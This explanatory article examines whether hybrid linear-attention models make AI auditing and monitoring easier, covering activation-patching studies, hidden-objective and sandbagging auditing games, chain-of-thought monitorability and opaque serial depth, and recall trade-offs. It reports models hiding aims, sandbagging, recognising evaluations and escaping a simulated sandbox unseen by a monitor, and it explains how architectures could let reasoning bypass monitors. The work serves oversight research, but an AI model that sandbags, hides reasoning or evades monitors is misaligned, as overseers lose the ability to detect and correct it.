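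In Nemotron-H, a hybrid from Nvidia, the vector entering the last softmax layer mainly favoured the garden, and the vector leaving it favoured the office. So the layer had used Alice to look up the place, and the result was now fixed. The researchers found the same kind of change in all twelve models they tested, including ordinary transformers, and it was always largest at a layer that contained attention. Nemotron-H has only four softmax layers, but they accounted for 95 per cent of the shift towards a finished answer.

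Recurrent layers carry the name to the softmax layer. Kale and colleagues tested this by replacing the outputs of selected recurrent layers in a run about Alice with outputs from a run about Bob. In one Granite model, replacing a single layer's output reduced the lookup of Alice to 18 per cent of its normal strength. In Nemotron-H, replacing the outputs of three selected layers together reduced it to 10 per cent. Replacing those of three comparison layers left it at 72 per cent, but added almost as much of a lookup for Bob as replacing the selected layers' outputs did. The information in Nemotron-H is evidently spread over many layers, so an auditor shouldn't expect to find a single place that holds the name.

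### Facts in the recurrent state

Kale and colleagues also found that some hybrids can retrieve a fact from a recurrent state. They tested the recurrent layers after the last softmax layer, which can no longer pass a query to a softmax layer. They replaced these layers' memories with memories from a story in which Alice and Bob had exchanged places. In Nemotron-H, this raised the odds of the kitchen against the garden in all 200 stories, by a factor of 2.7 on average. Three other hybrids showed smaller effects, with factors down to 1.3, and three showed none.

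The change in the odds usually did not alter the model's first choice, because the last softmax layer had already put the correct answer far ahead. When the researchers left out that layer's final contribution, the share of stories in which Nemotron-H's first choice was the place from the exchanged memory rose by 22 percentage points. The effect nearly vanished when the facts were numbers instead of places.

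This can be consistent with the scores of zero that Afendulev and colleagues found for exact recall from the recurrent state, because the two studies measured different things. A score of zero means the model never gave the correct value, but the odds can shift without changing the answer. Afendulev and colleagues say their tests show what each memory causes, not everything it contains. The studies also tested different models. In Qwen3.5, each group of linear layers comes before a softmax layer, so no recurrent layer follows the last softmax layer to provide this route to the answer.

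In all three studies, softmax layers did most of the exact lookup. The studies differ on what recurrent layers contribute. Afendulev and colleagues describe a compressed memory that shapes the style of a response, while the other two studies found specific information in that memory about what to look up. These findings are compatible because in split-prefill the model read the question only after the researchers had emptied one memory, so the remaining layers could still work out what to look up and pass that to the softmax layers. Neither *Who Asks, Who Answers* nor *The Key Handoff* tested whether instructions or personas act through the recurrent state, so that claim rests on a single study.

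Kale and colleagues also object to removal tests in general, including split-prefill, because removing something puts the model in a state it would not otherwise reach. They replaced internal values only with values the same model had produced on a similar prompt. The Address block gives their objection some support, since removal and replacement led to such different impressions of it.

### What an auditor could miss

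Suppose message 23 contains both the stranger's address and a sentence telling the assistant to forward the file there. If the assistant works like the Qwen3.5 models in these tests, it probably copies the address through a softmax layer, whose attention weights would point to message 23. The instruction may act largely through the recurrent states, which have no separate entry for each token. An auditor who examined only the softmax layers would find where the address came from but could miss what made the assistant send the file. An auditor who examined only the recurrent layers would have the opposite problem.

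For the same reason, deleting message 23 from the KV cache alone would be a poor test. The auditor has to rerun the model without the message, or at least replace both memories.

These results may not apply to planted instructions. The experiments used short prompts that requested a language or a persona, and none tested instructions that conflict with what a developer wants. An instruction to take a particular action may also depend more on exact recall than an instruction about style.

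Attention weights may also mean something different in a hybrid than in an ordinary transformer. Bandarkar and colleagues compared four hybrids with similar models without recurrent layers, and found that the hybrids' softmax layers gave more of their attention to the most recent tokens. This may be because recurrent layers have already brought older information forward to those positions. If so, a large weight on a recent token could reflect something from much earlier in the text. The researchers compared only softmax layers because they consider attention maps reconstructed from recurrent layers unreliable for comparisons between architectures.

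Bandarkar and colleagues also measured how similar a model's internal vectors are for the same sentence in English and in other languages. In ordinary transformers this similarity changed smoothly from layer to layer, while in hybrids it changed abruptly around the softmax layers, most of all at the first one. A tool that looks for a concept at one depth could therefore give quite different results one layer later. They can't yet explain these abrupt changes.

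### What linearity contributed

Almost none of this work depended on the linear update rule. Afendulev and colleagues swapped whole memories, which works whatever rule the model used to fill them. Zeng and colleagues removed and transplanted the outputs and states of blocks. The matrices that let one model use another's block were fitted to data and did not depend on linear attention.

Kale and colleagues came closest to using the linear structure. A Mamba-2 layer outputs a weighted sum of earlier values, and the formula for that sum implies that swapping the memory changes which value is stored under which key but leaves the query alone. This gave them the idea for the experiment with Alice and Bob, but the experiment itself was ordinary activation patching. The formula also could not be used to predict which models would use this route, since two of the three hybrids without an effect also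 have Mamba-2 layers.

In these studies, swapping a whole recurrent state shows that it carries the instruction to answer in French, but not which words put it there. The exact formulas could still help find those words. A backward sweep could divide a recurrent head's output among the tokens of the context. An auditor could then subtract what the words with the largest shares wrote to the state, check whether the model still answers in French, and compare the result with a rerun that leaves those words out. Ramesh's results suggest that the two results could differ in deeper layers, where leaving out a word also changes what later tokens write. No one appears to have tried this on a hybrid, although split-prefill already provides a behaviour that depends mostly on the recurrent state and is easy to score.

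## Does the architecture matter for the audits that are run today?

In the email assistant example, the investigator knows that the model forwarded the file and has a prompt in which to look for the cause. Most oversight starts with less information. *Loss of Oversight* (2026), a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. The report draws on 25 expert interviews. Exact attribution would mainly help with investigating incidents. Before deployment, an auditor does not yet know what the model will do wrong, and a monitor usually works from the text the model writes and the actions it takes.

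### Searching for an implanted aim

Researchers test auditing methods with games in which one group gives a model a hidden aim and another group tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams then tried to find this aim. Three had the model's weights and training data, and they found it using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the aim.

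The auditing game is evidence for giving auditors deep access, but it can't show which kind of access mattered, because the successful teams each had several kinds. Searching the training data works equally well for any architecture.

AuditBench, the set of 56 models from Sheshadri and colleagues, allows a more systematic comparison because an automated investigator can attempt the same audits with different tools. The investigator did best with tools that use only the model's replies, especially those in which a second model wrote many varied prompts. Tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped. Some tools that worked well when the researchers tested them alone did not make the investigator more successful. Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations.

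AISI ran a game in which auditors tried to detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide an ability. In December 2025 it published results for ten detection methods. The auditors could not reliably tell sandbagging models from honest ones, and the methods that used only a model's replies failed when the model imitated a weaker one well. Further training was the most dependable way to recover the hidden ability, and training on a single correct demonstration was enough. But the training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

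None of these exercises compared architectures. The AuditBench models are all softmax transformers, so results from them can't show whether a hidden aim is easier to find in a hybrid. The most successful methods also depend little on the attention layers, since an auditor can vary the prompts given to any language model or train it further.

Attributing an output to the prompt has a more basic limitation in these games, because the implanted aim is in the weights. Suppose a model has learned to flatter and praises a poem that a user asks it to judge. An exact attribution would assign shares of the praise to the poem, the request and the system prompt. The shares might be much the same for an honest model that praised the poem because it was good. The auditor would discover the flattery by comparing the model's replies to good and bad poems. Attribution is more useful once the auditor has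 an example of misbehaviour and wants to find what triggered it, such as a secret phrase.

### Behavioural tests, probes and mechanisms

Some researchers conclude that auditors should rely on behavioural tests and simple probes, and put less effort into working out detailed mechanisms. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a model's internal vectors using labelled examples. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares probes for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training examples. Probes that used the features of a sparse autoencoder generalised worse.

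Probes on the residual stream should also work on hybrids, but choosing the layer may need more care because Bandarkar and colleagues found abrupt changes around softmax layers.

Defenders of more detailed work reply that a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, and nobody has examples of an aim they haven't thought of. Behavioural tests also become less informative when a model recognises them. In 96 per cent of runs in a pre-release AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the auditor will learn little from more tests of the same kind and needs evidence from inside the model.

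This reply is a good argument for access to a model's internals, but a weaker one for linear attention. An auditor who suspects that a model recognises tests could look for a feature that represents "this is a test" and suppress it, whether the model uses linear or softmax attention. The formulas for linear attention could help show which words in the prompt activated the feature, but the auditor could also test this by changing those words.

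### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Architecture affects monitoring more directly. Monitors are often language models themselves. They review an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system.

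*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argued that transformers have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. Inside a transformer, information moves only upwards through the layers and forwards to later tokens. When the model processes a token, layer 20 can read the keys and values it stored for earlier tokens, but layer 5 can't. The last layer's result can reach the first layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A calculation with too many consecutive steps for one pass through the layers therefore has to go through text, where a monitor can read it.

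Auditors have a reason to care about architecture even if they never look at attention weights. If a design lets long chains of reasoning happen inside the network, a model can carry them out without writing them down.

### Counting the hidden steps

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) quantifies this argument. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without an intermediate step that people can read. The paper uses circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, instead of counting layers, because people disagree about what a layer is.

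A circuit breaks a function into elementary operations. In their version, an operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. The depth of a network's function $f$ is

$$\text{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\;\max_{P\text{ in }C}\;\text{length}(P)$$

where $C$ stands for any circuit of reasonable size that calculates $f$, and $P$ for a path through it from input to output. Operations that can run side by side do not add to the depth. The size limit rules out a giant table that lists the answer to every possible input. For a language model that writes its reasoning, the count starts again at every token, because people can read tokens.

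Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so the researchers construct one circuit and count its longest path, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Sums add little depth, because a circuit can add numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. Adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ steps.

Their simplest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps (a multiplication and the ReLU), the second takes four (a multiplication, two rounds of addition and the ReLU), and the output takes three (a multiplication and two rounds of addition), for a total of nine.

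The same method gives these bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length:

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

All four models have between 173 and 188 steps per layer. The length of the text has little effect on the count. In the smallest model, doubling the length adds 8 steps, because only 4 of the 26 layers attend to the whole text, and each of these sums over all tokens twice. The bound limits how many consecutive steps a model could take, but a trained model may use far fewer of them for anything like reasoning.

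### Linear recurrences and the parallel scan

A recurrent layer seems to remove this limit, because its state passes from token to token without going through text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a bound for recurrent networks that grows linearly with the number of tokens. They suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures so that people can still follow a model's reasoning by reading it.

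Taken literally, this would be an argument against Gated DeltaNet. But the bound is for recurrent layers in general, and the definition asks for the shallowest circuit, however the software actually runs the model. A linear recurrence has a much shallower circuit than a nonlinear one. Its update has the form $S_t=A_tS_{t-1}+B_t$, where $B_t$ is what the token adds, and two consecutive updates combine into one update of the same form:

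$$S_{t+1}=(A_{t+1}A_t)\,S_{t-1}+(A_{t+1}B_t+B_{t+1})$$

The matrices $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the layer's input but not on its state. A circuit can therefore calculate them for all tokens at once, combine neighbouring updates in pairs, and repeat with the results until one update covers the whole text. This method, called a parallel scan, takes 20 rounds for a text of about a million tokens ($2^{20}$).

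How much depth a round adds depends on the layer:

- In Mamba-2, $A_t$ is a single number. Combining two updates takes one multiplication and one addition, so 20 rounds have a depth of 40. The two sums over tokens in a softmax layer also have a combined depth of 40 at this length.
- In Gated DeltaNet, $A_t$ is a matrix. With keys of 128 entries, each round takes about 9 steps: one multiplication, seven rounds of addition for the 128 products, and one more addition for the later token's write. Twenty rounds have a depth of about 180.
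- In a nonlinear recurrent layer with a state of 128 numbers, a token also needs about 9 steps, for a matrix multiplication and a nonlinear function. But the tokens have to take their turns, so the depth is over nine million.

A full-attention layer of Gemma 3 1B, including its MLP, would have a depth of 191 on a text this long, so the delta rule adds almost as much depth as another complete layer. This increase over softmax attention is tiny compared with what a nonlinear recurrence would add.

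The scan works because each update can be known without knowing the state. Suppose a text describes a thousand swaps of cups, with a ball under one of them. Each round combines neighbouring pairs of swaps, or of the rearrangements they produce, so ten rounds are enough to find the ball. Planning is different when each decision depends on the outcome of the previous one and there are too many possible situations to list. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that shallow circuits can't solve some planning problems of this kind if widely believed conjectures hold, even though an ordinary computer can solve them efficiently step by step.

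A stack of linear recurrent layers can still compute decisions that depend on earlier results, because a layer's keys and gates depend on the states of the layers below. But the number of layers limits the number of such stages, as it does in a softmax transformer. The linear update that lets an auditor sweep backwards through a layer therefore also prevents a very long chain of hidden reasoning within that layer.

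Auditors can calculate a bound on this depth from a model's code in seconds, using a program that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released, but the program follows the operations as the code arranges them and does not look for a shallower circuit. For the Gemma models, its bounds were 27 to 29 per cent higher than those the researchers worked out by hand. If the code for a recurrent layer processes tokens in a loop, the program would presumably count every pass and give a depth in the millions, so someone would have to supply a version of the layer that uses a scan.

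### A second measure and its verdict on Kimi K3

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, November 2026) made the definition more specific and applied it to delta-rule models. Its measure, NLS depth, restarts the count only at outputs whose meaning comes from pretraining on text or other media that people understand. Tokens invented for private reasoning and vectors fed back in place of words do not restart it. NLS depth depends only on the architecture, the training recipe and how the model is run, so a developer can calculate it before training.

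The newer definition also allows more powerful elementary operations. Any function of two 32-bit numbers counts as one step, so a circuit can merge several steps of the older definition into one. The bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954 under the newer definition, compared with 4,490 under the older one. Figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

Sheffield and colleagues' conclusion about linear recurrences agrees with the calculation above. Mamba's depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's, even when the software processes one token at a time, because an equivalent parallel calculation exists. The parallel version rounds numbers differently, but their definition permits this. DeltaNet's overhead is somewhat larger than Mamba's, but grows only with powers of the logarithm of the text length.

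The table shows how the bounds grow with the number of layers $L$, the number of tokens $T$ and the vector width $D$. The rows for Mamba-2 and the delta rule follow from the scan, and the other rows come from the two papers.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Softmax transformer | $L(\log T+\log D)$ |
| Mamba-2 layers | $L(\log T+\log D)$ |
| Delta-rule layers | $L\,\log T\,\log D$ |
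| Nonlinear recurrent layers | $(L+T)\log D$ |
| Softmax transformer that repeats its layers $k$ times | $k\,L(\log T+\log D)$ |
| Transformer that reasons in $R$ unreadable vectors | $R\,L(\log T+\log D)$ |
| Model that reads, processes and rewrites an unreadable permanent memory | no limit |

Kimi K3's delta-rule layers give it a much higher depth per layer than standard transformers, which Sheffield and colleagues call "somewhat concerning" for monitoring. They add that stacking more ordinary layers to reach the same depth would probably be worse. They estimate that the depth of standard transformers will grow by about 22 per cent a year if current trends continue. At that rate, an architectural change that doubled the depth would add as much as three or four years of ordinary growth.

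Depth can overstate the danger because it counts every step equally. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a softmax-based model, has an unusually high NLS depth. Twice in each of its 61 layers, it repeatedly normalises tables of 16 numbers. This adds 12,200 steps, although the procedure has no learned parameters and can't do any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard this result as a flaw in their definition. They consider Kimi K3 more ambiguous. Its keys and gates are learned, so the additional steps could do useful work, but each step only multiplies and adds matrices. They suggest that a better measure might weight each path by the amount of computation along it.

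### Designs that hide much more

The largest increases in opaque depth in the table come from changes other than replacing softmax attention. A softmax transformer that feeds its final vector back into its first layer for 1,000 steps, instead of writing words, has 1,000 times the opaque depth of a single pass. Running the same layers several times per token also increases opaque depth. If the repetitions share one KV cache, the depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens, because information from a late repetition can reach an early one at the next token without going through text. An auditor who knows only that a model uses softmax attention therefore knows little about its opaque depth.

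Some successors of the delta rule would also lose the benefit of the scan. The delta rule is one step of gradient descent. If the memory's error for a new token is $\tfrac12\lVert S^\top k-v\rVert^2$, its gradient with respect to $S$ is $k(S^\top k-v)^\top$, and subtracting $\beta$ times this gradient gives the delta-rule update. A natural extension, a design in the family called test-time training, replaces the matrix with a small nonlinear network and trains it by gradient descent as the model reads. Its updates depend on the old weights nonlinearly, so neighbouring updates no longer combine into one simple update, and neither the scan nor the exact backward sweep applies. Sheffield and colleagues count test-time training as a substantial increase in depth, though they think reasonable definitions could assign a smaller increase to its simpler forms.

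Saving a recurrent state and loading it later does not create this problem by itself. Each layer continues from its own saved state, so the depth is the same as for one longer text. But if the operator keeps the state and discards the text, the model could use information from the earlier conversation that a monitor can't read.

### What models already do without writing

If the depth argument is right, models should have trouble with hard problems when they can't write anything down. AISI tests this with mathematics problems, which it rates by how long a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes without writing anything down, compared with problems rated at about 6 minutes for the best model tested before it.

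Architecture may be part of the reason. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes press reports that Astra has a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. According to some reports, it repeats its layers. Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and Sheffield and colleagues infer from this that Astra could plausibly be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. The reports concern repeated layers, which are separate from linear attention.

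In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and that better text prediction by the base model does too. A model can therefore learn to do more within the same number of layers. This limits what an auditor can conclude from low opaque depth, which restricts the number of steps in the longest chain but not how much the model achieves with each step.

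Low depth also does not guarantee that the written reasoning is honest or readable. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what they write in their chain of thought. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when instructed to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately ignore such effects, so a model whose reasoning has become gibberish during training can still have a low NLS depth.

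Monitors that see only actions have become less reliable too. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report these results in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* and say that some properties that support monitoring are weakening faster than they expected.

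These trends could make access to a model's internals, including the exact formulas for recurrent layers, more valuable. If a model stops writing down why it forwarded a file, the investigator has to find the reason in its computation. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that interpretability can soon replace reading the chain of thought. They expect interpretability to become harder as models reason more internally, because such models may follow several lines of thought at once or use concepts that people lack. They also cite some more hopeful evidence from a study of DiffusionGemma, a Google model that passes unreadable vectors between its steps. Researchers could often work out what those vectors represented.

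## What linear structure costs in capability

A model that is easier to audit helps only if people are willing to use it. Linear attention saves memory and time on long texts, but its recurrent state has a fixed size, so the model must lose some of what it reads. How much this matters depends on the task and on whether the model keeps some softmax layers.

### Why a fixed-size state loses information

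A linear attention head can fail to store values correctly when there are more of them than its keys have dimensions. For example, suppose a head with two-dimensional keys has to store the values 1, 2 and 3 under three keys of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle. The three keys add up to zero, and the head's output is linear in the query, so the outputs for the three keys also add up to zero, whatever the state contains. The correct outputs add up to 6, so no update rule can store all three values.

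Measured by least squares, the best possible state here returns −1, 0 and 1. Additive linear attention returns −1.5, 0 and 1.5. The delta rule, writing at full strength, returns about −2.6, −0.4 and 3, so it gets the newest value exactly right but makes the older two less accurate.

The delta rule can replace an old value and the gate can fade it, but neither lets the state hold more independent keys. The gate also acts before the model processes a later question, so it can erase information needed for the answer.

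Real layers are much larger. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model of the same name from the Allen Institute for AI. Each of the model's recurrent layers has 30 heads, whose states hold about 553,000 numbers in total. A 16-bit number can identify any token in a vocabulary of 65,536, so a perfect code could fit over half a million tokens into one layer. But a layer reads its state only by multiplying it with a query, and interference sets in much sooner. Once a plain additive state holds 97 unrelated values of equal length, stored under random keys with 96 entries as in Olmo Hybrid, the interference is typically as large as the value the query should return.

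### Recall tests on small models

Copying arbitrary text can require more information than a fixed-size state can retain, according to *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026). The paper cites two 2024 studies for this conclusion. Jelassi and colleagues reported that transformers copy text better than state-space models, and Simran Arora and colleagues studied how efficient language models recall associations.

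The Gated DeltaNet paper separated what the gate and the delta rule contribute. Yang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then hid one item in a long text and asked for it. These are the success rates in per cent for three pure recurrent models:

| Model | Pass key in repetitive text, 8,000 tokens | Number in essays, 4,000 tokens | Long identifier in essays, 2,000 tokens |
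|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (delta rule, no gate) | 98.8 | 18.6 | 47.0 |
| Mamba-2 (gate, no delta rule) | 30.4 | 56.2 | 47.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet (both) | 91.8 | 92.2 | 84.2 |

DeltaNet does best on repetitive text, which contains little besides the target worth storing, because its memory does not decay. Essays fill the state with other material, which DeltaNet cannot clear. Long identifiers are harder to store than numbers, and combining the gate with the delta rule helps most with them. Even with both, Gated DeltaNet found the number only 29.6 per cent of the time when the essays grew to 8,000 tokens.

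The same paper compared pure, hybrid and softmax models on six recall tasks that are more realistic, such as extracting facts from documents. RetNet, the first model in the table, uses additive linear attention in which stored information fades at fixed rates.

| Model | Kind | Average recall | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | pure | 22.9% | 19.08 |
| Gated DeltaNet | pure | 30.6% | 16.42 |
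| Transformer | softmax | 37.0% | 18.53 |
| Gated DeltaNet with softmax layers | hybrid | 39.0% | 16.07 |

A second hybrid, which also had Mamba-2 layers, reached 40.1 per cent. The pure Gated DeltaNet model predicted ordinary text better than the transformer, as measured by perplexity, but was worse at recall. Most of its deficit came from one extraction task, FDA, where it scored 23.7 per cent against the transformer's 52.2. On the other five tasks, it averaged 32.0 per cent and the transformer averaged 34.0.

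The hybrids' softmax layers could attend to only the previous 2,000 tokens, but the researchers also cut the texts to 2,000 tokens, so those layers covered the whole text. The result therefore doesn't show that a hybrid with such short windows can recall facts from long documents.

### Pure and hybrid models in 2026

By 2026, some pure recurrent models had caught up with softmax attention on average prediction error. Cerruti and colleagues trained softmax and four delta-rule designs at about 350 million parameters on 15 billion tokens. Two of the designs are newer than Gated DeltaNet. Kimi Delta Attention fades each key entry at its own rate, and Gated DeltaNet-2 also has separate gates for erasing and writing. The hybrids had one softmax layer for every two recurrent layers. With Muon, the better of the two training algorithms tested, the softmax model finished with a loss of 2.349. The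 others finished as follows:

| Design | Pure | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 2.334 | 2.299 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 2.397 | 2.321 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 2.290 | 2.273 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 2.415 | 2.345 |

Pure Kimi Delta Attention clearly beat softmax, and pure DeltaNet did slightly better than softmax. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smallest differences mean little. The ranking also contradicts Yang and colleagues' earlier comparison, in which Gated DeltaNet predicted text better than DeltaNet. How recurrent designs rank evidently depends on how researchers train the models. Cerruti and colleagues didn't test recall.

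Average loss is a poor guide to recall because most tokens in ordinary text don't require it. Li and Merrill therefore compared loss on different groups of tokens, using three models of about a billion parameters each that the Olmo Hybrid team had trained on the same data: a transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet model and a hybrid. Late in training, the pure model and the transformer had about the same average loss over all tokens. On tokens that completed a five-token sequence from earlier in the text, the pure model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher, which means it typically gave the right token a probability 10 to 18 per cent lower. It made up for this with lower loss than the transformer on words such as nouns and verbs that didn't continue a repeated sequence.

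The 7-billion-parameter hybrid predicted most kinds of words better than its softmax counterpart, but it had almost no lead on long repeated sequences. In an artificial test, the softmax model was better at closing brackets opened earlier in the text. The hybrid was better at remembering which of two people had a given role. Li and Merrill suggest that recurrent layers help a model track the situation a text describes, though they call this explanation speculative.

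Better update rules have narrowed the recall gap only a little. In *Gated DeltaNet-2*, Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models and repeated the six recall tasks. Their pure Gated DeltaNet-2 model averaged 29.9 per cent, compared with 28.1 for pure Gated DeltaNet, 38.1 for a transformer and 42.3 for a Gated DeltaNet-2 hybrid. They kept the 2,000-token limit, so the reservation about the hybrids' windows still applies.

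In another test, the model had to return the value of one key from a text containing several. At 2,000 tokens, the pure Gated DeltaNet-2 model succeeded 51.4 per cent of the time, the transformer 66.6 and the hybrid 84.6. Scores on such tests are noisy in models this small. For example, when the task was to find a long identifier hidden in 4,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet scored 27.6 per cent in its own paper and 60.6 in this paper.

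Gated DeltaNet-2 was also unstable on long texts. When Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained it on sequences of 64,000 tokens in *KDA+*, 3 of 8 pretraining runs broke down. They traced the problem to the separate erase gate, which makes the layer read what it should erase along one direction and subtract it along another. If the key is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the erase gate lets through only the first entry, a stored vector $(0.8, -0.6)$ becomes about $(0.51, -0.98)$, which is 11 per cent longer. The ordinary delta rule would leave this vector unchanged because it is at right angles to the key. Over thousands of tokens such increases can multiply. In one run that finished normally, an entry of the state had exceeded $10^{36}$.

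This also matters to auditors, because Yao and colleagues' guarantee that an update never enlarges an existing error does not hold for this layer. The effect of a small edit to the state could therefore grow, although the propagation formula remains exact.

KDA+, the researchers' repair, restores the guarantee. Its pure and hybrid versions, with about 1.6 billion parameters, recalled less as texts grew longer. On RULER, a set of tests on long texts, the pure model averaged 17.4 per cent at 32,000 tokens and the hybrid averaged 31.7. At 64,000 tokens, the scores were 16.3 and 18.7. At 128,000, twice the length used in training, the pure model scored 11.6 and the hybrid 8.8, both poor results. The comparison included no softmax model.

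### Evidence from larger models

All the larger models discussed here are hybrids. Olmo Hybrid gives the cleanest comparison, because its developers kept the data and training recipe close to those of Olmo 3, a softmax model of the same size. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet. Merrill and colleagues report that the hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. On RULER, a long-context test, the hybrid scored 76.9 per cent at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used the same method to extend their context length. With a newer method, the hybrid scored 85.0. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored 95.8 per cent and the hybrid 92.8.

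However, the recurrent layers replaced Olmo 3 layers that look back over a window of only 4,096 tokens, and both models have full attention in the remaining quarter of their layers. So the experiment shows that recurrent layers can be better than attention over a short window, but not that they can replace full attention.

Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers also differ slightly from those in Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, because they can erase up to twice the old value. This changes the matrix in the update from $I-\beta kk^\top$ to $I-2\beta kk^\top$. With $\beta=1$ and the key $(0.71,-0.71)$, the new matrix exchanges the two rows of the state, so a single token can swap two stored values, as the program line `a, c = c, a` does. According to theory, an ordinary transformer can't reliably follow arbitrarily long sequences of such changes in one pass. Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrids can also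 solve some problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone, such as following a series of swaps and then looking up an earlier value at the resulting position. Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers can follow the swaps because they multiply one token's matrix by the next, and the same kind of multiplication gives delta-rule layers their greater opaque serial depth.

Moonshot AI reports a similar advantage in *Kimi Linear* (2025). Its 48-billion-parameter hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 47.9 for a Gated DeltaNet hybrid and 47.2 for a model that used only a memory-saving form of softmax attention. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, the Kimi hybrid scored 84.3 and ran nearly four times as fast as full attention. At a million tokens, it generated each new token 6.3 times as fast.

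Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained three hybrids in the style of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, each with 31.6 billion parameters, and changed only their recurrent layers. Average scores on knowledge, code, mathematics and common sense were 60.1 with Mamba-2, 61.3 with Kimi Delta Attention and 62.7 with Gated DeltaNet-2. The choice of recurrent layer therefore affected scores even though the hybrids also had full softmax layers. An auditor might prefer Mamba-2 because its token weights are the simplest of the three to explain, but it scored lowest in this test. The researchers did not train a softmax-only version, so the results don't show how the hybrids compare with a softmax transformer.

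Alibaba's use of Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3.5 suggests the company is confident in hybrids, but this choice can't replace a comparison with a matched softmax model.

### A developer that went back to softmax

MiniMax, another Chinese company, abandoned its hybrid design. MiniMax-Text-01 combined softmax attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention, but the later M2 model uses softmax in all 62 layers, as Raschka notes in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, which MiniMax published in October 2025.

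According to Sun, the hybrid seemed to match full softmax attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team developed a measure of this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match softmax attention, but didn't know whether the measure would still predict real performance in even larger models. Harder tasks also require far more computing power to show a statistically clear difference between two architectures.

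The other reasons concern the cost of running the model. Linear attention was much more sensitive to rounding, so operators could not easily store its state with fewer bits. Reusing the processed beginning of a prompt was harder. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, was also harder. If the large model rejects a draft token, a recurrent layer has to go back to a saved state. Sun thought all three problems seemed solvable.

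MiniMax's experience is strong evidence against judging a hybrid by a few benchmarks, but weaker evidence against delta-rule layers. MiniMax's hybrid used Lightning Attention, which lacks the delta rule. Yang and colleagues group it with RetNet because its memory fades at rates that don't depend on the text. Scholak (2025), whose team builds hybrids, likewise objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* to readers who took MiniMax's post to mean that efficient attention was dead.

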